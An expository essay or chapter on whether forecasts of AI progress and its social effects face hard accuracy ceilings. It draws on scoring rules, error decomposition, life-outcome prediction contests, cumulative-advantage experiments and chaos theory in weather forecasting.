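# Are There Hard Ceilings on Forecasting AI Development and Its Social Effects?

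## What would count as a hard ceiling on forecasting?

A hard ceiling on forecasting AI would be a limit that no data, model or forecaster could overcome. Forecasting AI means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, when they will be able to do it, and how that will affect jobs, politics and daily life. Forecasters extend past trends, survey researchers, hold tournaments on questions with set dates and, increasingly, ask AI systems. A forecast may fail because of a hard ceiling, or because the forecaster had thin data or a bad model, in which case someone else could have done better.

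A forecaster might try to predict the best AI system's score next December on some benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to test AI systems, or the unemployment rate ten years from now. The models that will set the December score may already be in training, and the companies training them know things that outsiders do not. Nobody has such an advantage in predicting unemployment, which will depend on recessions, elections and inventions that have not happened yet. Both forecasts will probably be somewhat wrong, but what could make either of them impossible to improve?

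A ceiling here means the best accuracy, by a chosen measure, that any method could reach on a given question with given information.

### Keeping score

A forecaster who gives a system a 70% chance of passing some threshold by December isn't necessarily wrong if the system falls short. Probability forecasts can only be judged over a long run. One test is calibration, which means that events happen as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so seven in ten of the events given a 70% chance happen. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If half of all new models beat the previous record, someone who answers "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which models will do it.

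The usual remedy is the score that Brier (1950) developed for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

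Now take an event with a true chance of 0.7 and a perfect forecaster, who knows this and says so. When the event happens the squared gap is 0.3², or 0.09. When it does not, the gap is 0.7², or 0.49. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and no honest skill will bring it lower. Nor will bravado. A forecaster who says 0.9 in the hope of looking sharp can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than someone who knows nothing and says 50%. In general, if the true chance is p and the forecaster says q,

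expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when q equals p. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule strictly proper when forecasters get their best expected score only by stating their real probability. The formula shows that the Brier score is strictly proper.

For a quantity such as the unemployment rate, researchers more often report R², the share of variation in outcomes that a prediction accounts for. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the forecasts' total squared error to the total squared error from always predicting the average. It is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts that do no better than the average. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...* that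 R² can also be negative, because a model fitted to one set of cases can do worse than the average on another. The measure also works for yes-or-no events if the forecasts are probabilities.

How predictable something appears depends on the measure of accuracy and the cases chosen. Using a single set of Twitter data, Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) showed in *Prediction and explanation in social systems* that one defensible choice of measure and cases could lead a researcher to report "extremely accurate" predictions, while another left 60% of the variation unexplained. Any claim of a ceiling therefore has to specify the measure and the exact question.

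### What the forecaster knows

The 0.21 in the example looks like a fact about the event. Whether it is one depends on where the 0.7 came from.

Suppose the question is whether a company will release a new model by the end of the quarter. Half of companies have finished training and release on time with probability 0.9, while the other half have not finished and release on time with probability 0.1. An outsider who cannot tell which companies have finished sees a release half the time, so the best available forecast is 50%, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. An insider who can tell forecasts 0.9 or 0.1 and has an expected score of 0.09 either way. Both make the best forecast their information allows, yet they have different ceilings for the same events. In terms of R², the ceiling is 0 for the outsider and 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64 for the insider.

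The outsider's record also doesn't show that the classes exist. Its calibration is perfect and its score stays at 0.25, as they would if the outsider were forecasting fair coin flips.

Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, shows exactly how the ceiling depends on information for a different score, logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The largest possible improvement over a forecaster who knows only the overall frequencies equals the mutual information between the outcome and the "declared information set", which is the average drop in uncertainty about the outcome from learning that information. In the example, it is about 0.37 out of a starting uncertainty of 0.69, so learning the class removes 53% of the logarithmic loss, compared with 64% of the Brier score. Replacing the information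 with a summary lowers the ceiling, unless the summary keeps everything relevant to the outcome, in which case the ceiling stays the same.

The ceiling also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Catt uses a textbook series in which each value is a constant φ times the previous one, plus fresh noise. The best attainable R² for a forecast h steps ahead is φ raised to the power 2h. If unemployment behaved like this from year to year with φ at 0.95, the best possible R² would be 0.90 one year ahead, 0.36 ten years ahead and 0.05 thirty years ahead. With φ at 0.3, it would be 0.09 one year ahead and under 0.01 two years ahead. A forecast's horizon is the time beyond which it is no better than a baseline, such as the historical average. Accuracy doesn't always decline steadily with time, though. In Catt's example of a monthly series with a yearly rhythm, the current value is almost useless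 for a forecast six months ahead but quite informative for one twelve months ahead.

All of these figures hold only if the assumed process is the real one, and if the "fresh noise" is noise to everybody.

### Splitting the error

Researchers who study the prediction of people's lives have a standard way to separate the error that a better method could remove from the error that it could not. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, begin with cases that are "observationally identical", meaning alike in every feature that the forecaster has. Any method must give such cases the same prediction, and the best one, if squared error is the measure, is their average outcome. With X for the features, Y for the outcome and f(X) for the prediction,

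E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

The left side is the expected squared error. The first term on the right is irreducible error, the variation in outcomes among cases for which the forecaster has identical information. The last term is learning error, the gap between the forecast and the best forecast possible from the same information. The formula for the Brier score above is this equation for a single event. An outsider who always said 60% about the model releases would have an irreducible error of 0.25 and a learning error of 0.01.

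More data can mean more cases or more features, and the two affect these errors differently. More cases reduce learning error but not irreducible error. More features reduce irreducible error, but they may increase learning error because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. Thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion combinations, far more than the number of cases most forecasters can learn from. Adding features can therefore raise the ceiling on accuracy while leaving the forecaster further below it. This is a danger in forecasting AI, where many things might matter and there are very few comparable past episodes.

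Lundberg and colleagues attribute irreducible error to three sources. Some relevant facts were never recorded, some were recorded too coarsely, and some arose only after the forecaster stopped collecting information, so nobody could have recorded them in time. For someone forecasting next year's benchmark scores, an export ban that a government has not yet thought of is an example of the third source.

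Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, put a similar idea in terms of skill and luck. "Skill" covers whatever stable qualities of a person or product make for success, and "luck" is randomness that has nothing to do with those qualities. Let F be the share of the variation in success that is left among cases of equal skill. Then

F = 1 − R²,

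where R² belongs to an ideal model that measures skill perfectly and knows exactly how skill translates into success. In a pure skill world F is 0 and the ideal model is always right. In a pure luck world F is 1, and the ideal model does no better than predicting the average for everyone. Martin and colleagues compare the extremes to the return of a comet and the roll of a die. In the example of the model releases, if a company's class is all there is to skill, F is 0.09/0.25, or 0.36.

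The two formulas are nearly the same algebraically, but they describe different ceilings. Lundberg and colleagues hold fixed the features that were actually measured, while Martin and colleagues hold fixed a quality that they say is generally not directly observable. Martin and colleagues' ceiling is therefore the one that would remain after ideal measurement, and we can't locate it from the performance of any actual model. If a model has an R² of 0.48, the ceiling is at least 0.48, but it could be 0.5 or 0.95. Their own best models accounted for less than half of the variation in how far posts spread on Twitter. They suspected that much of the rest was chance, but conceded that better features might be found.

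### Yan and Rahal's objection

Yan and Rahal (2025) take up that concession in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, a short correspondence in *Nature Computational Science*. They argue that "irreducible" always means irreducible relative to an information set. An outcome that is hard to predict from today's surveys may be trivial to predict from data nobody collects yet. They cite epigenetic data, chemical marks that affect how genes work, which only recently became practical to measure.

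Yan and Rahal propose a finer division of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world and would remain even with perfect features, a perfectly measured outcome and the true function linking them. All other uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge, whether because of an imperfect model, a badly measured outcome, or missing or badly measured features. Much of what Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible error counts as epistemic under this division. Yan and Rahal conclude that nobody can know that a practical ceiling has been reached, because nobody can tell when the last of the epistemic error is gone. They also worry that officials who believe bad outcomes are unpredictable may stop trying to prevent them.

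How much of the idea of a ceiling is left?

The claim that there is a ceiling relative to a given task still holds. Lundberg and colleagues had already written that the task fixes the irreducible error and that only changing the task can reduce it, so there is little dispute about the mathematics. Knowing a relative ceiling is also useful because it settles whether to hire a better modeller or look for better data.

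With enough repeated cases, researchers can estimate such a ceiling. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues did this in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) with a method they call table lookup, which groups the cases that share every feature and predicts the average outcome of each group. With enough cases per group, no rule using the same features can do noticeably better. They then measured the completeness of existing theories, meaning the share of the possible improvement over a naive guess that each theory achieves. A leading theory of how people value lotteries was 95% complete despite a large average error, because nearly all of that error came from people valuing the same lottery differently. The best model they tried of the mistakes people make when imitating a random sequence was only 24% complete. Raw accuracy alone would not have shown how close each model was to its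 ceiling.

The estimates are less reliable where exact repeats are rare. *As good as it gets?* (Anderson and Bjarnadottir, 2024) assumes that similar cases must receive similar predictions and calculates the lowest error that any model obeying this rule could reach. For the fuel economy of 392 cars, the bound was an average error of 0.85 miles per gallon, and the best model tested reached 0.90. For quarterly stock returns, company accounts could explain at most 24% of the deviation, and the models tested barely beat a constant guess. The bound is not guaranteed to hold, however, and in simulated data with sharp jumps the true model beat it. Researchers dispute whether AI progress comes in sharp jumps, so a bound that assumes smoothness would presuppose an answer.

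*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) offers a similar lesson about predicting which emotion people will see in a text. Depending on the estimator, a ratio comparing the estimated ceiling with the actual error ranged from 0.38, which implies ample room for improvement, to 1.03, which implies none. The weaker claim that at least about 33% of the error was irreducible held up. It may therefore be possible to defend a lower bound on irreducible error even when the ceiling can't be estimated precisely.

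Neither of this chapter's two forecasts involves even that much repetition. There is only one history of AI, and we cannot observe unemployment over many otherwise identical decades. For questions like these, Yan and Rahal are right that a track record cannot establish an absolute ceiling.

Their argument has a weakness, though, in how it treats time. They define the perfect feature set as drawn from a possibly infinite collection of features in the universe, but a forecaster can use only what exists when the forecast is made. If an outcome depends on an event in the intervening years, the forecaster has to predict that event from earlier facts, which may not determine it. Yan and Rahal partly concede this. They accept that some outcomes may be genuinely random, that some data may be impossible to collect, and that a vote three elections away is harder to predict than the next one. But they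 deny that anyone can tell from the errors alone how much of the difficulty is permanent. One could still try to derive a limit from how a system works.

### Three claims under one name

"AI is unpredictable" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often passed off as evidence for another.

The strongest claim is that better prediction is impossible in principle, even with complete knowledge of the present and unlimited computing power. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect, now called Laplace's demon, that had such knowledge and would be uncertain of nothing. Physicists have since described theoretical systems whose future even the demon could not know, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025). Claims of this strength need a proof or a well-tested physical theory, and for social systems there is rarely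 either. Hofman and colleagues wrote in 2017 that, apart from some special cases, specifying a theoretical limit for such systems remained an open problem.

A more modest claim is that no obtainable information would make the prediction better. Whether or not the future is already fixed, nobody could gather and use enough of the relevant facts before the event. This claim matters most for planning, but it is vague until someone specifies who would obtain the information and with what resources. A company with an unreleased model, for example, can obtain information about next December's benchmark score that the public cannot, so the public's ceiling is lower than the company's and would rise if the company published more. Disclosure would not help in the same way with unemployment in ten years, because nobody can disclose events from the intervening decade that haven't happened yet.

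The weakest claim is that nobody has predicted better so far. Cantrell and colleagues, for instance, trained thousands of models for each of 484 outcomes in the lives of American teenagers and their families, and the median R² was 0.03. This is strong evidence about present methods applied to those data. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) set out two further conditions for concluding that the phenomenon itself limits prediction. The models must be varied enough, and the data plentiful enough, for the best model to come close to the best possible one. The poor results must also not be due to missing features or a badly chosen definition of the outcome. They found that the Fragile Families Challenge, a well-known contest to predict such outcomes, did not meet these conditions well enough to show that lives are inherently unpredictable.

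No number of failed forecasts can show that AI forecasting has hit a hard ceiling, because a new method could succeed next year. Someone who claims there is a ceiling has to explain why the information forecasters lack will remain unavailable. A single method that reliably exceeds the supposed ceiling would refute the claim.

### Six mechanisms

Salganik and Narayanan (2024), in *Limits to prediction*, the introductory reading for a graduate course at Princeton University, list six such mechanisms. They set aside whether the universe is deterministic, and they assume that computing power and algorithms are no serious obstacle. They expect the following limits to outlast improvements in data and methods, at least in part:

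- In some systems, of which weather is the standard case, tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the outcome.
- Success attracts attention and so breeds success, which can turn a lucky start into a large lead. Misfortune can build up in the same way.
- People act on what they expect. Investors trade on any pattern they find in prices, and the pattern goes away.
- Some relevant inputs are unobserved, or unobservable.
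- There may be too few cases to learn from. Salganik and Narayanan call this the "8 billion problem", since even a dataset covering everyone alive would have only so many rows.
- The relation between inputs and outcomes changes over time, so that a model fitted to the past goes out of date.

Salganik and Narayanan count the first three as properties of the system and the rest as properties of our ability to observe it. They contrast such problems with telling photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, which has no significant ceiling because the picture contains all the information needed, examples are practically endless, and cats don't change their appearance in response to the classifier. In forecasting AI, the relevant information is scattered and partly secret, examples are few, and companies and governments respond to what they think is coming.

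Even with a list of mechanisms, we still don't know how high the ceiling is. In an earlier edition of the course, Salganik and Narayanan hoped to find ways to quantify irreducible error, but they report that they did not succeed. They also hoped to determine which fields are more predictable than others. Narayanan has given up on such comparisons because they depend so heavily on how researchers frame the task and what data exist. Salganik still hopes the comparisons will become worthwhile.

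## How predictable are social outcomes when the data are rich?

Social scientists can look for a ceiling by giving many researchers the same excellent data and seeing where their forecasts stop improving. They have done this for school grades, evictions and births. For hit songs, they went further and let the same songs compete several times from the same starting point. Nobody can do either for AI as a whole. But many questions about AI concern people, companies and products, and these studies help show how well such outcomes can be predicted from rich data.

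### The Fragile Families Challenge

An American study has followed thousands of children born in large cities around 2000. Researchers interviewed parents and teachers, visited homes, tested the children's vocabulary and, at age nine, interviewed the children too. By then they had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families. In 2017, when the age-15 data had been collected but outsiders had not yet seen them, the organizers set up a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge.

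*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports how 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children and their families when the child was 15. The outcomes were the child's school grades and "grit", or perseverance, the family's eviction and material hardship, and whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. The organizers gave the teams the outcomes for half the families, then scored their predictions on other families whose outcomes had been withheld.

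The best R² was about 0.2 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did only slightly worse than the winners, and better than many of the other entries. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. Thousands of further variables improved the predictions very little. Cantrell and colleagues also got poor results for hundreds of other outcomes, which suggests that the six the organizers picked were not unusually hard to predict.

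The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were much closer to each other than to the truth, and combining them brought no substantial improvement. They also tended to fail on the same families. This could mean that they had all reached the ceiling for these data, or equally that they all lacked the same information. In *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us*, a commentary published with the results, Garip suggests that the surveys may have missed something essential about the families that everyone got wrong, and that the dataset may have been too limited for machine learning to show its strengths. Part of the pattern is also arithmetic, since a forecaster with little information will stay close to the average and make the biggest errors on the families furthest from it.

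The task was easier than a real forecast in one respect. The teams could see how the first nine years of life related to outcomes at 15 for half of the same cohort. A forecaster working when the children were nine would have had no such examples, and someone forecasting the effects of AI has none either.

### What the winning model missed

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families, choosing many children whose grades were far above or below the winning model's prediction. They identified their three sources of irreducible error from these interviews.

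Later events explain some of the prediction errors. A girl given the pseudonym Bella had a stable and apparently happy childhood. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of high school. A smaller event was enough to throw off the prediction for Charles, who attended an online school. In the only term the study counted, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games, and his grade average was 1.75, compared with a predicted 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother stopped him from working there.

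In other cases the relevant facts existed by age nine, but the survey did not record them. Lola did better than expected, perhaps because an elderly neighbour used to get her ready for school and her grandparents took her in. The survey did not measure this support network. Hennessey did answer a question about how close she felt to her mother, choosing the lowest of four options, "not very close". But that option also covered children with far less troubled relationships. Hers involved physical fights and being kicked out of the house. The model predicted an average of 2.71 for her, and she reported 1.25.

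Interviews after the fact can make almost any outcome look explained. Other children lose a parent and keep up their grades, and 40 families cannot show how much of the total error comes from each source. The more informative result is that the interviewers, who had hoped to learn what was missing, found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. One boy's landlord, for example, built him a gym in the basement, which a survey designer would hardly think to ask about and very few families would report.

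Adding many such questions would reduce irreducible error, but it would also leave fewer children with each combination of answers to learn from. The Challenge had 2,121 training cases for grades, and eleven yes-or-no questions have 2,048 possible combinations of answers, which leaves an average of about one child per combination.

Statistical models avoid this by assuming some structure, for example that the effects of different features simply add up. But even strong assumptions don't help enough here. Lundberg and colleagues imagine an expert who cuts the list to 1,000 features and lets them interact only in pairs. The model would still have 500,500 parameters to estimate. They expect prediction to be easier when an outcome's past value is a good guide to its next value, or when the forecast looks only a day or so ahead. Some AI questions are like this, such as what next month's record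 will be on a benchmark that has been rising steadily.

### Deaths in Denmark and births in the Netherlands

The Challenge left open whether a few thousand families were too few. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, argued that far more detailed data lead to a different conclusion. They used Danish government registers, which contain day-by-day records of the diagnoses, jobs, incomes and addresses of about six million people. Their model, life2vec, treats each life as a text, with events in place of words. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and learns by filling in events that the researchers hid.

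The life2vec model used records from 2008 to 2015 to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the next four years. It scored 0.41 on a version of the Matthews correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. This was 11% better than the baselines, which included actuarial life tables and simpler neural networks.

The improvement is real, but it doesn't make lives highly predictable. A correlation of 0.41 corresponds very roughly to an R² of 0.17, about what the Challenge's winners achieved for grades. Death is also a favourable target because medical records document illness beforehand, and life2vec did better on people with more health events. An eviction may not be preceded by comparable records. Savcisens and colleagues also used life2vec to predict people's answers to four questions about extraversion. It beat random guessing, but its lead over a simpler network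 was statistically significant for only two questions.

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used a small survey and some used registers covering the whole population. The contest scored predictions by F1, which combines the share of actual births that a model found with the share of its predicted births that happened. A perfect model scores 1.

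| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes to learn from | 987 | about 4 million |
| Share of people who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| F1 of a model using basic demographic facts | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| F1 of a model using only stated intentions | 0.64 | no such data |
| F1 of the best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Births that the best model found | 66% | 64% |
| Predicted births that happened | 91% | 55% |
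| F1 at the estimated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The winners were established methods that combine many decision trees. An adapted life2vec and a language model trained on life histories written as text both scored 0.57 on the registers, slightly below the winner. Data on more people would not have helped much, since the gains became marginal beyond about 100,000 people in the registers and diminished beyond about 1,000 in the survey.

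The survey's lead is smaller than it looks, because births were more common in the survey data and F1 tends to be higher when the event is more common. After Sivak and colleagues matched the share of births, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, with a wide margin of error because the test group had only 395 people. Still, the model using four million life histories did not outperform the one using fewer than a thousand questionnaires. The main reason seems to be that the survey asked people whether and when they intended to have a child. Only 38% of the survey entries did better than a model based on that answer alone.

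Sivak and colleagues also estimated a ceiling from reproductive biology, without relying on the contest entries. They simulated people whose age, partnership and intentions determined everything except how soon a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy survived and whether contraception failed, which were left to chance. They then fitted a model with age, partnership and intentions as inputs, so only chance could make its predictions wrong. The range in the table reflects different assumptions about how many births result from failed contraception.

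This ceiling is unusual because it is derived from how a system works, but the true ceiling could be higher or lower than the estimate. Genetic or medical data might predict some of what the simulation treats as luck, which would raise it. But the simulated people never change their minds, separate or lose a job, so the ceiling for real people could be lower. The best models perform well below the estimate, and Sivak and colleagues cannot say how much of the gap is due to missing information and how much to other kinds of chance.

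### Why good posts fail

Births and deaths mostly happen to people one at a time, whereas a product's success depends much more on what other people are doing. That dependence adds unpredictability that better records of individuals might not remove.

Martin and colleagues used data on 852 million Twitter posts to predict, before any sharing began, how often users would share each one. Their best R² was 0.42, or 0.48 for the posts with complete information. A post's content was almost useless for prediction, with an R² below 0.05 even when the model included the same link's past success. The author's past success alone predicted sharing nearly as well as all the features combined.

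To see how much of the remaining error could be due to chance, Martin and colleagues simulated posts spreading through an artificial network of seven million users. Each post had a fixed infectiousness, the average number of new people each person passed it to. They started the same post from the same user 1,000 times, so any differences between the runs came from chance.

When all posts were equally infectious, at a level that roughly reproduces the size of real cascades, a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the starting conditions could reach an R² of 0.93. When infectiousness varied by just 15% around an average of 0.2, the limit fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew the exact value for every post. The drop is surprising because known differences usually make forecasting easier. It probably occurs because the most infectious posts sometimes spread very widely, and how widely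 they spread depends largely on luck.

Small errors in estimating quality lowered the limit further. With infectiousness at 0.3, R² dropped from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the forecaster's typical error rose from 20% to 30%. These figures come from a simplified model and shouldn't be applied to other markets. The sensitivity to error matters more than the exact figures, because estimating an unreleased AI product's appeal to within 30% would be a good result.

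### Running history eight times

Nobody can rerun a real market to check whether a hit won because it was the best product. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran several copies of a small one. Their website, now known as Music Lab, let 14,341 participants listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without knowing what others had done. The website randomly assigned the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads.

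Different songs became popular in different worlds. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among the people who chose independently. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Success was also more unequal in the worlds where people could see the counts.

The process behind this is cumulative advantage, in which success brings further success. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give enough detail to follow it step by step:

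1. Two songs are equally good, but a few of the first visitors happen to download one of them and not the other.
2. The website shows the counts. In the version that listed songs in order of popularity, a visitor had almost a 50% chance of listening to the top song and about a 5% chance of listening to one in the middle.
3. People could download only what they had heard, and about 40% of listens led to a download. At that rate, the next 100 visitors add about 20 downloads to the leader and 2 to the song in the middle.
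4. The counts are now further apart, and the next visitors see the larger gap.

Pólya's urn is a standard mathematical model of the process. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each draw takes a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. After 1,000 draws the urn always holds 1,002 balls, but the number of red balls is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,001, so nobody can predict at the start which colour will be in the majority.

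The forecast improves once the process is under way. If the urn holds 51 balls of each colour after 100 draws, there is about a 95% chance that the red share will settle between 40% and 60%. Martin and colleagues note that in real markets, too, forecasts that "peek" at early results generally do much better than forecasts made before launch. Opening-weekend sales, for instance, are a good predictor of a film's total earnings, but they are available only after the studio has made the film.

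Cumulative advantage has limits, though. *Leading the Herd Astray*, another Music Lab experiment, with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' true popularity so that the least popular songs appeared the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not last across the market as a whole. The strength of the effect is also less certain than its existence. Making the counts more prominent raised unpredictability by about 50%, but Salganik and Watts note that this difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

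They also repeated the experiment with 2,930 older and more international participants. The overall inequality between songs was about the same as among the mostly teenage visitors, but the ranking of the songs changed considerably. A ballad called "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. Someone who had studied the first market could have forecast the inequality in the second quite well and still been wrong about where many of the songs would rank.

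### What carries over to AI

Most of these studies concern a single child, birth or song, whereas many AI questions concern totals, such as how many people will be out of work. Individual luck can largely cancel out in a total. If 10,000 people each have an independent 15% chance of having a child, the expected number of births is 1,500 with a standard deviation of about 36, even though nobody can predict which of them will have one. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter model with an R² of about 0.34 for individual cascades, but about 0.98 when average predicted and actual sizes were compared.

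Individual errors cancel out only if they are independent. Suppose a recession affects everyone at once, so that the outcomes of any two people have a correlation of just 0.01. The standard deviation then rises from about 36 to about 359, nearly a quarter of the expected total. Adding more people no longer helps much, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the shared cause. An economist who can't say who will lose a job might therefore still predict unemployment well in an ordinary year, but miss the effect of a new AI system that changes hiring everywhere. We can't tell from the poor results of the Fragile Families Challenge, or from the averaging argument, whether unemployment in ten years is predictable.

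Questions about the best AI system are different again, since they depend on whichever company is ahead. If five companies each have an independent 30% chance of passing some threshold by next December, the chance that at least one will pass it is 83%. The best expected Brier score is then 0.14 for whether any company will pass and 0.21 for whether a particular company will. This difference in predictability shrinks if all five face the same technical obstacle or depend on the same supplier of chips.

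Cumulative advantage matters most for questions about which firm, product or technical standard will win. A popular AI model may attract developers who build tools for it, which makes it more useful and attracts more customers, whose payments help fund the next model. None of the experiments tested this, and popularity may influence buyers of AI systems less than it influences teenagers choosing songs, because a company can try several models on its own work before it pays for one. In Music Lab, older participants each listened to about twice as many songs as younger ones, and success seemed to be more predictable among them, which hints that such testing matters. Early luck may therefore matter more, relative to quality, when products are hard to compare or when people benefit from using the same product as everyone else.

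The Dutch contest suggests that asking people what they plan to do is a cheaper way to improve predictions than collecting more data of the same kind. For AI, that would mean asking companies about models in training and data centres under construction. Forecasters would need to discount these answers more than a survey respondent's, because companies have reasons to impress investors and mislead rivals. They would also learn little about anything beyond the companies' own plans.

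Totals also depend more on the winners in AI than they do in an urn. When a few firms account for most of an industry's spending, their individual luck doesn't cancel out, and one firm's failed model or change of strategy can move the total. To the extent that cumulative advantage concentrates the AI industry, it makes the totals harder to predict as well.

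## Does chaos set a time limit on forecasts?

Much of the unpredictability in births and hit songs comes from chance. Chaos can limit a forecast even when nothing is left to chance and the forecaster knows the rules exactly, because a chaotic system magnifies small errors in the forecaster's measurements of the present. The standard example is the weather, and meteorologists have argued for sixty years about how many days ahead a forecast could ever reach.

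### How errors grow

If two copies of a chaotic atmosphere start a fraction of a degree apart, the difference grows exponentially, on average, until they are no more alike than two random days from the same season. This is called sensitive dependence on starting conditions. It affects weather forecasts because the computer's copy of the atmosphere is always slightly different from the real one.

If the error is δ₀ at the start and grows at a rate λ, then after t days it is

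δ(t) = δ₀ exp(λt).

The forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error its user will tolerate. Solving for the time when that happens gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

If Δ is the typical error of a guess based on the historical average, T is the forecast's horizon.

An error doubles in ln 2/λ days, so a doubling time of five days means that λ is about 0.14 per day. Suppose a forecaster knows today's temperatures to within half a degree and can tolerate an error of four degrees. The error reaches four degrees after three doublings, or 15 days. With thermometers twice as accurate, it takes four doublings, or 20 days. Each further halving of the initial error adds only five more days, so a forecast for 100 days ahead would need measurements accurate to about four millionths of a degree.

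Regular systems are easier to forecast than chaotic ones. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (2025) gives limits for systems under constant random noise. If the system repeats the same cycle, the horizon is roughly proportional to the cycle's length divided by the size of the noise, so halving the noise roughly doubles the horizon. If the system is chaotic, the limit has the same logarithmic form as T, and halving the noise adds only one doubling time.

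Real errors grow more slowly than the formula predicts as they approach the size of a guesser's errors, and λ is only an average growth rate. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) shows how growth can vary, using a set of three equations from 1963. Small errors hardly grow from some starting states and soon ruin the forecast from others. Weather services therefore typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points. When the forecasts spread apart quickly, the forecaster knows that the coming week is less predictable than usual.

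With chaos of this kind, longer forecasts require more precise measurements but remain possible in principle. A person could forecast to any chosen date by measuring the initial conditions precisely enough, and Laplace's demon, with no initial error, could forecast any distance ahead.

### A limit that better measurements cannot move

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who wrote the 1963 equations, later made a much stronger claim. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), he argued that in some systems two nearly identical states become as different as two random ones within a fixed time. This time, in a phrase Palmer quotes, "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder points out in *The Real Butterfly Effect* (2020) that people commonly use "butterfly effect" for any sensitive dependence, but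 Lorenz meant something else. Meteorologists now often reserve the term for his stronger claim.

The claim depends on the atmosphere having structure at every size. Storm systems a thousand kilometres across contain clouds, and the clouds contain eddies. Errors in the position of a storm system double in about three days, errors in clouds double faster, and errors in eddies faster still. Small errors also spread to larger scales, so an error in an eddy eventually causes an error in the forecast of a storm.

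Suppose that a forecaster who observes only the storm systems can see five days ahead. Observing the clouds as well delays the moment when errors reach the storms, but by only 2.5 days if errors in clouds grow twice as fast. Observing the eddies adds 1.25 days. If every finer scale adds half as much time as the one before, the total is

5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 5/(1 − ½) = 10 days.

Palmer does the same sum starting from seven days and gets 14 days. The table compares this with ordinary chaos, starting from an error already at the tolerated limit.

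| Number of improvements | Ordinary chaos: each halves the initial error | Many scales: each adds a finer scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 days | 5 days |
| 2 | 10 days | 7.5 days |
| 3 | 15 days | 8.75 days |
| 10 | 50 days | 9.99 days |
| 20 | 100 days | just under 10 days |

The total depends heavily on the ratio. If each finer scale added 90% as much time as the last, the total would be 50 days, and if each added the same five days, there would be no limit. Whether a limit exists therefore depends on how much faster small errors grow than large ones, which physicists have to determine by measurement and simulation.

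According to Lorenz's *Climatic Predictability* (1975), errors at the smallest scales of weather reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they produce errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind at the larger scales, however well the forecaster initially measured those scales. These errors then double every three days, so a one-degree error grows to eight degrees after nine more days. Lorenz concluded that there is an absolute limit of a few weeks on forecasting day-to-day weather.

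Nobody has rigorously derived this limit from the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow. Palmer relates the question to a prize problem about whether those equations always have smooth, unique solutions.

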